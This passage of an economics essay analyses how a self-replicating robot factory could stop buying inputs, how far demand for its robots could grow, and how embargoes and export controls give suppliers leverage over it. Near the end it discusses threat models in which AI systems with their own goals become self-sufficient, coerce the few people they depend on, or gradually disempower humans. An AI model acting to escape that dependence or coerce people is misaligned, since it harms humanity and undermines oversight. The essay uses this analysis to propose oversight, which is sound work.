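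*Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) presents a more recent design, which starts from a list of materials that lunar soil can supply and uses 3D printing for the major components. This is a sensible way to avoid designing a machine that needs an unavailable metal, but the machine is still only a design.

### A printer that makes some of its own parts

Engineers at the University of Bath and volunteers elsewhere built RepRap, a desktop printer that melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers to make parts, including many of its own. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimate that people had made about 4,500 of these machines in two and a half years.

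On May 29, 2008, a copy of a 3D printer made its first part in Bath. The parent printer had printed all the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself. People bought the motors, electronics and steel rods and assembled the copy.

Printed plastic parts made up 48 percent of the first RepRap model by count, or 13 percent when Jones and colleagues included nuts, bolts and washers. By mass, the printed share was probably about a tenth, since the machine weighed 14 kilograms and contained 1.2 litres of plastic. RepRap's website gives 70 percent for a version of the machine. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) projected that the share excluding fasteners could reach 67 percent soon and 94 percent with three new printing heads. He left some electronics, motors, cable and the heating element for the far future.

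The next model weighed half as much and cost €350 instead of €500, but it made slightly less of itself (46 percent). The need to buy parts didn't stop the number of machines from growing from four at the start of 2008 to about 2,500 by October 2009. The designers had chosen parts that were cheap and available worldwide, and the project was far too small to exhaust the supply. This growth doesn't measure self-copying, because nobody knows how many machines were printed by other RepRaps and how many came from laser cutters or commercial printers.

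Jones and colleagues also mention a research robot from 2003 that assembled a copy of itself from a few ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds. That roughly corresponds to the first of NASA's demonstrations. Making all the parts from metal stock, let alone from ore, was calculated in these studies but not demonstrated.

### When to stop buying

An enclave's owner should make an input sooner if its price is rising, its absorption date is near, the enclave needs a lot of it, or the production steps resemble ones the enclave has already mastered. A simple comparison combines these reasons. Making the part pays when

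(buying price − own production cost) ÷ plant cost per unit of yearly output > growth rate of the robot stock.

The left side is the yearly return on a plant for the part. The right side is what the same money would earn if the owner used it to build more robots.

Suppose the robot factory, which uses twenty gearboxes per robot, could make a gearbox for $300 in a plant that costs $500 for each gearbox of yearly output. At the original price of $500 per gearbox, the plant would return 40 percent a year while the robot stock grows by 67 percent, so the factory should keep buying gearboxes. At $750, the plant would return 90 percent and growth would fall to 50 percent, so the factory should make its own. The return and the growth rate are equal at $600, so a price rise of only 20 percent is enough to change the decision in this example, which ignores the time it takes to build the plant.

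A large order lets the enclave build a plant of efficient size, and familiar production steps lower its costs. Prices don't give enough warning if a plant takes years to open, though. To avoid a shortage, the owner has to start construction by

absorption date − time to build and qualify the plant.

### A possible order

The following order is inferred by applying the rule to the earlier counts and lead times, and none of the studies reports it. "Doublings" is the number of times humanoid output could double from its 2025 level before it used all of today's supply.

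| Order | Input | Reasons to make it early | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Castings and frames | Simple steps; every machine needs them | Cheap and plentiful |
| 2 | Motors | Winding and assembly suit robots; about 8 doublings | Need magnets and wire |
| 3 | Reducers | About 5 doublings; around twenty per robot | Need precise grinding |
| 4 | Machine tools | About 10 doublings; other new plants need them | Need bearings and controls |
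| 5 | Bearings | Every joint and spindle needs them | World output is huge; need special steel |
| 6 | Power electronics, which control the current to motors | Every motor needs them; assembly is familiar | Need specialised chips |
| 7 | Magnets | Several kilograms per robot | About 12 doublings; unfamiliar chemistry |
| 8 | Advanced chips | Prices already rising; AI needs many | Hardest steps; long lead times |

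Castings come first mainly because they are easy to make. If steel and aluminium parts stay cheap, a foundry may earn a lower return than more robots would, and the owner could reasonably start with reducers instead.

There is less agreement about when to start making motors. Sells left them for the far future, and Metzger and colleagues would keep importing robot motors to the Moon even after robot frames could be made there. Both were thinking of small, general-purpose equipment. A factory that builds thousands of identical robots can justify special winding machines, so an enclave should probably make motors earlier.

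A good argument for moving machine tools to the top of the list is that making them early speeds up the production of reducers and bearings. But a toolmaker needs precise bearings and electronic controls to finish any machine, so the enclave would replace one import with several others. Bearings could also move up if the shortage is in precision types, because the figure of tens of billions a year covers all types.

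Chips come last in every plan here that gives an order, but the enclave may need to start work on them before parts it learns to make sooner. On the earlier assumptions, an enclave that already used a tenth of the supply of advanced chips would need all of it after 5.3 years. An American chip plant takes 38 months before it can start processing wafers, so construction would have to begin within about two years, and the plant would still depend on lithography machines from outside. On the slower growth path, work on a reducer plant could wait much longer.

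### Designing the input out

Engineers can also change the product so that it no longer needs the scarce input. Aluminium can replace copper in many wires, but an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to have the same resistance, though it weighs half as much. The extra thickness matters little in overhead power lines, but it makes aluminium hard to use in a motor that has to fit inside a robot's wrist.

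On the Moon, this change would save an enormous amount of digging. The NASA team calculated the soil needed per kilogram of product as

share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

Lunar soil contains about 14 parts of copper per million. If copper is 1 percent of a machine and the factory recovers 93 percent of it, the factory must process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. If it used aluminium instead, which makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, it would need less than one kilogram. On Earth, ore with 0.5 percent copper would reduce the amount needed for copper to a little over two kilograms, so an enclave there has much less reason to switch to aluminium unless copper becomes expensive.

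Using fewer elements overall has a similar effect. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of equipment to supply all its materials. NASA's simplified design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. The comparison assumes that machines made from so few elements would work well enough.

Poor materials can slow growth. Metzger and colleagues assume that machines made from crude lunar alloys weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals. At 4 kilograms of parts an hour, the first factory would have to run for 76 days to make its original 7,285 kilograms of machinery, but 190 days to make the heavier version. They expect better alloys to eliminate the extra weight by the fourth generation.

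RepRap shows other drawbacks of avoiding bought-in parts. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) describes early machines as fiddly to calibrate and less robust because their designers wanted to use as few of these parts as possible. Glue could have replaced most of the nuts and bolts, but it would have made repairs harder.

For the robot factory, suppose engineers replace ten of the twenty bought gearboxes with simpler gears that the factory can make at negligible cost. The new robot does 20 percent less work and sells for 20 percent less.

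| Price of a bought gearbox | Yearly growth, standard robot | Yearly growth, simpler robot |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 67% | 63% |
| $750 | 50% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 47% |

The simpler robot speeds the factory up only once gearboxes are expensive, and slows it down before then. It also can't do some precise jobs, because simple gears usually have more play between their teeth. A tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder moves the hand of a 70-centimetre arm by 1.2 millimetres, which is acceptable for carrying boxes or pouring foundations but not for fitting the bearings in a gearbox. The factory would therefore do best to save its bought gearboxes for the robots that do precise work.

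## Evidence on whether people could absorb the output

Buying fewer gearboxes for each robot reduces what the factory has to pay, but it needs customers as long as it buys anything. If its output keeps doubling, would people want that many robots, and could they pay for them?

### Who would buy

In the original example, the factory keeps two of every three robots and sells the third to pay for the gearboxes. The buyer can be a firm, a household or a government.

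Firms buy a robot if it earns back its price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. But as robots spread, they also compete with each other, and an hour of their work becomes less valuable. If an hour of its work were worth only $1, the same robot would take almost three and a half years to pay for itself. A furniture maker that fills its plant with robots also has to sell more furniture, so much of the demand from firms ultimately depends on households and governments. The enclave's own suppliers are an exception, because the enclave buys what they make.

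Governments might buy robots to build roads or care for the elderly, but also to make weapons. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A government that fears a rival therefore has reason to keep ordering robots.

Online commenters on Binder's estimates disagreed about whether growth needs buyers at all. One argued that companies produce things because somebody eventually wants them, so as long as humans stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as people want more stuff. The commenter wondered who would buy a car every other day. Another replied by imagining someone who lands on an alien planet and builds larger and larger automated factories. The factories could keep doubling whether or not the native animals wanted the products, because the machines they made would be used to make more machines.

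The reply is right about a sector that makes everything it needs. It also allows for an exception: the natives may have resources that the factories need, and the newcomer might then trade some products for them. An enclave that buys gearboxes fits this exception. It needs outsiders to want enough of its robots to pay for the gearboxes, but they don't have to want everything it makes.

The first commenter still doubted that people in control of the machines would want endless growth, and thought the suggested motives, arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, were special cases. Binder attributes reinvestment to competition between firms and countries, which is a more ordinary motive.

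### How much people could use

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years at one doubling a year. By his figures, an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, so tenfold growth would take five and a half years. Neither time includes the several years he expects the economy to take to reach that pace.

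Binder doesn't show how he got the figure, but it looks reasonable. American output per person is roughly three to four times the world average after adjusting for prices, so tenfold growth would give everyone about three times what the average American has now. An error wouldn't change the timing much, because even if people could use forty times today's output, that would add only two doublings. Binder also leaves out goods that cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions.

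The enclave starts from a far smaller base than the whole economy. If each of the world's 8 billion people used one humanoid robot, and each robot lasted ten years, replacing worn-out robots would take 800 million a year. That is almost 16 doublings of the 16,000 made in 2025, and today's output of planetary reducers is enough for only five doublings. Unless suppliers expand enormously, the enclave would run short of parts long before people ran out of uses for robots.

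However, sales could fall sharply once everyone had a robot. If yearly sales doubled until then, the last year's sales would make up about half of all the robots in use. After that, people would buy only replacements, averaging a tenth of the stock each year, so yearly sales would drop by four-fifths. The drop would be even larger at first because most of the robots would be nearly new.

### When lower prices stop raising revenue

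Even before everyone has a robot, cutting the price can start to reduce revenue. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) explains this by supposing that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a lot, while curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. People buy for every use worth more than the price. When the price is high, a cut makes many new uses worthwhile, but when it is already low, few uses are left to add.

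Suppose a city has 1,000 possible uses for robots, and the number worth at least a price p is 1,000 × e^(−p ÷ $10,000). The price elasticity of demand is then p ÷ $10,000.

| Price of a robot | Robots sold | Revenue | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50 | $1.5m | 3 |
| $20,000 | 135 | $2.7m | 2 |
| $10,000 | 368 | $3.7m | 1 |
| $5,000 | 607 | $3.0m | 0.5 |
| $2,500 | 779 | $1.9m | 0.25 |

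If robots start out filling 5 percent of their possible uses, sales can double almost three times before revenue starts to fall. At that point, nearly two-thirds of the possible uses still have no robot.

Bessen fitted a similar curve to long records of how much cotton cloth, steel and cars Americans consumed per person. The revenue columns below show what his elasticities imply for a 10 percent price cut.

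| Product | Early elasticity | Change in revenue | Late elasticity | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +13% | 0.02 (1995) | −10% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +30% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +84% | 0.15 (2007) | −9% |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts raised sales only a little.

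The direction of change is more believable than the exact figures. Bessen's curve fits the data very closely, but prices, incomes and consumption all moved in long trends, so many other curves would probably fit about as well. His basic model also leaves out close substitutes. If buyers switched from steel to aluminium and plastic, demand for steel could look satisfied even though people still wanted more of the things it had been used to make.

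These changes took between about 100 and 185 years, but an enclave could go through them much faster, because they depend on how far the price has fallen relative to income. Steel prices fell roughly a hundredfold between 1860 and 2011. If an enclave supplied the whole market and faced an elasticity of 2, its price would fall that far after about 13 doublings of output, and sooner if the elasticity dropped along the way.

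Robots might take longer than cloth to saturate their market, since new software can give the same machine new uses. The enclave could also make other products. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) suggests that today's technologies may make some industries shrink while others grow.

### Could customers afford it?

People who want a robot may be unable to afford one. In the simplest version of Bessen's model, purchases depend on the price divided by the wage. If the price of robots halves but automation also halves wages, households buy no more robots than before.

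If wages fall, sales depend more on what owners spend, on government transfers and on credit. Suppose workers spend 95 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 40 cents. If automation shifts $100 billion from wages to profits, consumer spending falls by $55 billion. If the owners put that $55 billion into new factories, total spending stays the same, and a robot maker may sell more. If they hold it as cash and nobody else borrows and spends more, companies lose $55 billion of sales.

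*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two colleagues, models how smart machines could leave people less able to buy what the machines produce. In the model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings fund investment. When software takes over their work, they earn and save less, so the next generation has less capital, and output can end up lower than before. This result depends on wage earners doing the saving. If the machines' owners reinvested most of their profits, as Binder expects, capital would keep growing.

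Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes a world where computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but output keeps growing as people build more computers. The model assumes, as most growth models do, that all income is either spent or invested, so a general shortage of demand cannot occur. Binder's planner model also excludes such a shortage by assumption, so neither model provides evidence on whether owners would spend or invest the money.

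Another commenter on Binder's estimates expected competition from robots to lower households' pay while the boom's demand for energy and materials raised prices. Interest rates might also rise, leaving people who had moved to worse-paid jobs unable to refinance their debts. But if the boom also drew people into factories, as Binder thinks it might, machinists could earn more while office workers earned less.

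If wages fall generally, weak purchasing power is probably a greater danger to the conventional economy than to the enclave's growth. Every dollar the enclave spends on gearboxes is income for the gearbox maker, its staff and its suppliers. If the enclave spends all its sales revenue on inputs from outside, outsiders as a group get back as much as they pay. Sales can still fall short if the people who earn that money neither buy robots nor lend or invest it. As the enclave learns to make more of its own parts, outsiders earn less from it, but it also needs to buy less from them.

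### When governments refuse cheap goods

China's factories already make much more than Chinese households buy. In the first ten months of 2026, the country exported $1.04 trillion more in goods than it imported, according to The Straits Times' *China’s trade surplus soars past US$1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026). A property slump has made consumers reluctant to spend, and domestic car sales fell in October for the twelfth month in a row. HeadTopics' *China's trade surplus surpasses $1 trillion for a 2nd straight year* (2026) puts the ten-month surplus at more than $310 billion with the European Union and about $266.5 billion with the United States.

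European customers wanted the imported plug-in hybrid cars. In the year to September 2026, EU imports of these cars rose 86 percent while their prices fell 20 percent, according to AsiaOne's *China, EU strike deal to halve Chinese hybrid exports* (2026), and more than half now come from China. Spending on these imports therefore rose about 49 percent (1.86 × 0.80 = 1.49). If the lower price explained the whole increase, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.8, but that is probably too high because Chinese companies had another reason to ship hybrids.

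That reason was the extra tariff of 7.8 to 35.3 percent that the EU has charged on Chinese electric cars since 2024, on top of the standard 10 percent duty (electrive, *EU considers tariffs on China-made hybrids*, 2026). The EU didn't apply the extra tariff to hybrids, and its imports of Chinese hybrids rose from 107,000 in 2024 to 302,000 in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in Ma and Tao's *China, EU hybrid auto trade deal secures export growth* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026) finds that shipments of electric cars soon returned to their earlier level despite the tariff.

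The EU then turned to quotas. Under a deal reached in October 2026, China could at first sell it 350,000 hybrids a year, with the limit rising by 6 percent annually from 2028 to 2030, according to The Business Times' *The limits of China’s trade concessions to Europe* (2026). European officials think this could cut Chinese hybrid exports by more than half from the level projected for 2026, while China describes it as growth from 2025. Provisional quotas took effect on December 1. They allow each large exporting country to sell at most slightly more than 15 percent above its 2025 sales, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU announces provisional import quotas on hybrid passenger vehicles*.

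The EU may soon be able to restrict imports faster. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the European Commission planned to propose on December 9 an emergency brake that would let officials impose restrictions before finishing an investigation.

The US government proposed tariffs in November 2026 on goods from 14 economies that it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed rate for China is up to 20 percent, or up to 40 percent if talks go badly, but nothing has taken effect yet, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) calculates that the 20 percent rate would add at most 10 percentage points to existing tariffs on Chinese goods. China's commerce ministry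 calls overcapacity a pretext for protectionism, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports. Cheap imports are only one motive for the proposals, which also help replace tariffs that the US Supreme Court struck down in February, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

The running example shows why a quota would hurt an enclave more than a tariff would. Suppose buyers still pay $30,000 for a robot, but $5,000 of that goes to a 20 percent tariff. The factory receives $25,000, enough for 50 gearboxes instead of 60, and its growth slows from 67 to 60 percent a year. At the EU's top rate for electric cars, 45.3 percent including the standard duty, it would still grow by about 52 percent a year. But if every market had a quota that rose by 6 percent a year, the factory could eventually grow by at most 6 percent a year,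 assuming its price and design stayed the same. Scarcity might let it charge more per robot, which would help for a while.

So far, governments have refused only a small part of what China sells. Chinese exports to the EU rose 17.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026. An economist at Capital Economics, quoted by HeadTopics, notes that the EU's measures cover only a small share of China's exports. Europe also has a reason to let cheap goods in, because they ease living costs.

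China is an imperfect comparison because it runs a trade surplus. An enclave that spent all its earnings on inputs would buy as much as it sold, so its customers' governments couldn't complain about a trade deficit, but they could still object to lost jobs. The EU's hybrid quotas apply to every exporting country, and their legal basis is the threat to European carmakers, which a seller with balanced trade could also pose.

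Binder argues that regulation would slow an automated economy but not stop it, because production would move to places that allowed it. This argument applies less well to an enclave, since moving the factory doesn't reopen a market that has closed to its products. The enclave's access to markets would therefore depend heavily on what it sells. The American proposals exempt some goods that domestic suppliers can't readily provide, although the exemptions for China are narrower. A country that makes no capable robots would have similar reasons to import them, at least until they threatened jobs there. Cars from the enclave would compete with local factories from the start.

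## Embargoes and export controls as evidence on leverage

Suppliers can refuse to sell to an enclave, just as governments can close their markets to its goods. As long as the robot factory has to buy gearboxes, gearbox makers could slow its growth by selling fewer or stop it by selling none. They could also insist on inspecting the factory before they ship. How much power this gives them depends on how well embargoes work, and China and the United States have recently imposed several on each other.

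### How trade gives one side power

Albert Hirschman studied trade as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In 1938 Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied about 1.5 percent of Germany's imports. A break in trade would therefore have badly damaged Bulgaria's economy with little effect on Germany's.

Hirschman separated two effects of trade. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from the goods it imports. The influence effect is the hold it gains over a partner that can't easily do without the trade. The economist Eichengreen describes how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners. When a gearbox maker sells to an enclave, the influence effect gives the maker some hold over the enclave, but the supply effect strengthens the enclave, which can then build another robot.

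Farrell and Newman (2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Many networks have a few hubs that almost everyone uses, such as SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Gearbox makers could use both effects on an enclave by withholding gearboxes and by inferring from its orders how many robots it planned to build.

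A hub gives leverage only when there are laws and agencies to control it. The European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could use SWIFT against others only when all its members agreed. Some goods have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, where too many countries sell it for any one of them to control the supply.

### Rare earths in 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, and Japan detained its captain. Within about two weeks, Japanese importers reported that rare earths from China had stopped arriving. China produced more than 95 percent of the world's supply at the time. Japan released the captain on September 24, but shipments didn't recover until late November.

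China's reported 2010 embargo on rare earth exports to Japan is weaker evidence that embargoes work than it looks. Beijing denied ordering one, and Japanese port records don't show a uniform drop in imports. Importers had barely begun to run short when Japan gave way, and China was applying other pressure, including the detention of four Japanese construction company employees.

China had separately cut its worldwide export quota by about 40 percent that year. Prices of many rare earths rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011, then collapsed as buyers used less and smugglers got around the quota. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese state-backed funding, opened a processing plant in Malaysia in late 2012. China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Buyers began replacing Chinese supply within about two years of the dispute, but a decade after it Japan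 still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

### Rare earths in 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford had to close its Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. After talks in June, the United States lifted its recent restrictions on chip-design software in return for faster Chinese licences.

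China went much further on October 9, with a rule covering any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce, and China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States shelved the tariff and delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that China's rare earth exports rose 75 percent from September to October, after three months of decline.

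The truce is still temporary. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China has suspended its October 2025 rules until January 10, 2027. China has also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27. Ordinary licensing continues, and China still forbids sales to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

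Gallium has been especially hard to replace. China supplied 99 percent of it in 2024, and prices jumped after it introduced controls in August 2023. More than two years later, no Western project was expected to reach a useful scale within the next year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.*

### Chips and lithography machines

The controls on China's chip industry have worked more slowly. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet machines, which can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, at higher cost. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made this way. But China still has no commercial supplier of EUV machines, one of its 35 chokepoints.

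In 2023, the Netherlands also restricted exports of some DUV machines. Chinese memory makers have since stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The makers remain vulnerable because the machines need ASML's maintenance. Without it, the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

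A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would exploit this. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that a ban on selling and servicing could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. A House committee approved a narrower version by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, but neither chamber has passed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. The Dutch government rejects the bill as a breach of its sovereignty.

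The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies can get around these controls by renting the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleges that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips barred from export to China.

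China's lack of EUV machines is good evidence that export controls have slowed it down somewhat, but the controls have been much less useful for bargaining. China hasn't given up its AI industry in return for chips. It told its biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, which guarantees customers for domestic ones, and retaliated by restricting rare earth exports.

### When withholding works

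These cases suggest six conditions for leverage. The last column applies them to gearboxes for an enclave, based on the earlier evidence about the industry.

| Condition | Rare earths, 2025 | Lithography machines | Gearboxes for an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | China does about 85% of processing | Only ASML makes EUV machines | Makers in several countries |
| No near substitute | Few for magnets that must work hot | DUV machines do part of the job | Simpler gears suit rough work |
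| Small stockpiles | Weeks at some carmakers | DUV machines for three years of expansion | The owner decides |
| Slow replacement | Years | More than seven years for EUV | Perhaps one to three years |
| Suppliers act together | One government issues licences | The US and the Netherlands disagree over DUV | Several governments would have to agree |
| More harm to buyer than seller | Rare earths are a tiny share of China's exports | A full servicing ban would cost ASML 14–15% of revenue | Depends on the enclave's share of sales |

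The processing figure comes from Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*, while Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026) gives about 70 percent for refining. Either share is large enough that an embargo could quickly cause a shortage.

For an input that a factory uses up, a complete embargo stops production for

time needed to replace the supply − time the stockpile lasts.

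If an embargo cuts off gearboxes, and the enclave has six months' stock but needs eighteen months to start making its own, it stops building robots for a year. The embargo limits how many robots the enclave has, but those already built keep working. Withholding electricity or repair parts would affect existing robots too, just as losing ASML's maintenance would affect machines already in China.

How many suppliers must refuse to sell to the enclave depends on how much it buys. If it needs a tenth of the world's gearboxes, it can get them all from makers with a tenth of world output, provided it can outbid their other customers. A shortage is certain only if makers of more than 90 percent of world output refuse to sell. If the enclave needs 60 percent of world output, refusal by makers of just over 40 percent is enough. Suppliers' leverage therefore grows with the enclave's purchases until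 the enclave starts making its own parts. Resale through other countries raises the share that must refuse, as it has with chips.

A larger enclave is also a more valuable customer. In the running example, the factory makes 3,000 robots a year worth $90 million and buys gearboxes for $30 million. A one-year gearbox embargo costs the factory $60 million, ignoring other inputs, and the gearbox makers $30 million in sales. The makers lose less, but they might go bankrupt first if the factory was their main customer. A company that sells to an enclave therefore has little reason to join an embargo unless a government forces it to or pays for its losses.

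### Why threats speed up replacement

An embargo gives the buyer a strong reason to find another source. Farrell and Newman write that the United States' 2018 cutoff of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicts the same effect from the MATCH Act. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there are early signs that he may be right. The Information reported in July 2026 that a Chinese company had begun making an immersion DUV machine, though analysts doubt that China can produce many soon.

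The robot factory's figures show how small a risk could change its plans. At $500 per gearbox, a plant to make its own would return 40 percent a year, against 67 percent from building more robots. A year without gearboxes would cost the factory $1,000 for each one it normally uses ($60 million ÷ 60,000). Since the plant costs $500 per gearbox of yearly output, making gearboxes pays if

($200 saved + yearly chance of an embargo × $1,000) ÷ $500 > 0.67,

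which is true once the chance exceeds about 13 percent. The real threshold is somewhat lower, because an embargo would also spoil the return on extra robots. The calculation ignores the time it takes to build the plant.

Suppliers who want to keep their leverage should sell cheaply and avoid threats, but cheap gearboxes also let the enclave grow faster. An inspection that every customer accepts from the start would probably alarm the enclave's owner less than a sudden demand backed by an embargo.

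In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own earlier work for overlooking how a weaker country might respond. A country that depends on a much larger partner has more reason to plan how to end that dependence than the partner has to preserve it. An enclave would have a similar advantage over its suppliers. Its owner would think constantly about the few parts the enclave couldn't make, while a gearbox maker has many customers to worry about.

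### Is dependence a safety margin?

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee discuss AI systems' dependence on people as a protection against systems with goals of their own. Cotra thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they could wipe out humanity, because they would otherwise lose the people who keep their power plants and chip factories running. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. On Lee's timeline, this protection would last for decades.

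Cotra sees two ways it could fail much earlier. If only thousands or hundreds of people were needed, AI systems might coerce them or find enough willing helpers. Very capable AI might also skip most of today's industry by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. She doesn't claim to know how likely that is. Lee thinks it would take longer.

Even tens of millions of people whose work an enclave depends on offer little protection if they can't act together. A bearing maker in Japan may not know that its bearings go to the enclave, and its workers need their wages. The European Union's trouble with SWIFT suggests that the number of people involved matters less than whether someone has the authority to stop shipments.

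*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their labour, taxes and consent. Each time AI replaces some of that participation, somebody profits, and people have a little less power to object to the next replacement. An enclave that began making its own castings, then motors, then gearboxes would fit this pattern. The decline might be uneven, though. Advanced chips come last in the replacement order suggested earlier, so a few companies such as ASML could keep a great deal of leverage after thousands of other suppliers had lost theirs.

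Binder doubts that governments would hold back for long, since production would move to countries that allowed it. Even if the United States and China stopped, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. He also expects governments to have less reason to listen to their citizens once they no longer need them as taxpayers or soldiers, as already happens in some countries that live on oil revenue.

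The dispute over DUV machines fits Binder's account, because allies disagree and ASML would lose sales. The EUV ban is a partial counterexample. It has lasted seven years despite strong commercial pressure, probably because only one company makes the machines and only one government has to license them. Restraint therefore seems easier to achieve for EUV machines than for gearboxes.

### Who could oversee the supply chain

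Cotra proposes mapping AI production and counting the people, machines and power plants it needs, then tracking those numbers over time. This would show how quickly the safety margin was shrinking. Researchers could begin with public data, but companies would have to disclose how automated their plants are.

Governments are already building more intrusive systems for chips. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued a rule on data centers that rent computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data center will give such a company access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US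 AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). If a data center refuses to say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, let Congress review licences for sales to China, and press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

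These measures target China rather than automated factories, but the same methods could work for gear grinders. A government could require a licence for large orders and make the seller find out whether people or robots will run the machines. These rules would be harder to enforce than controls on advanced chips, because toolmakers in Germany, Japan and China all sell precision machines and no single country controls the technology.

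Even the chip controls have given way to diplomacy. In 2024 American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

Export controls also don't apply to domestic sales. If an enclave in Ohio bought gearboxes from a plant in Michigan, the government would need a different law to stop the shipment. The War Production Board had that kind of authority over metals and machine tools in the 1940s, but used it to speed up production. A government that expected military or economic gains from the enclave would have the same reason to send it more gearboxes.
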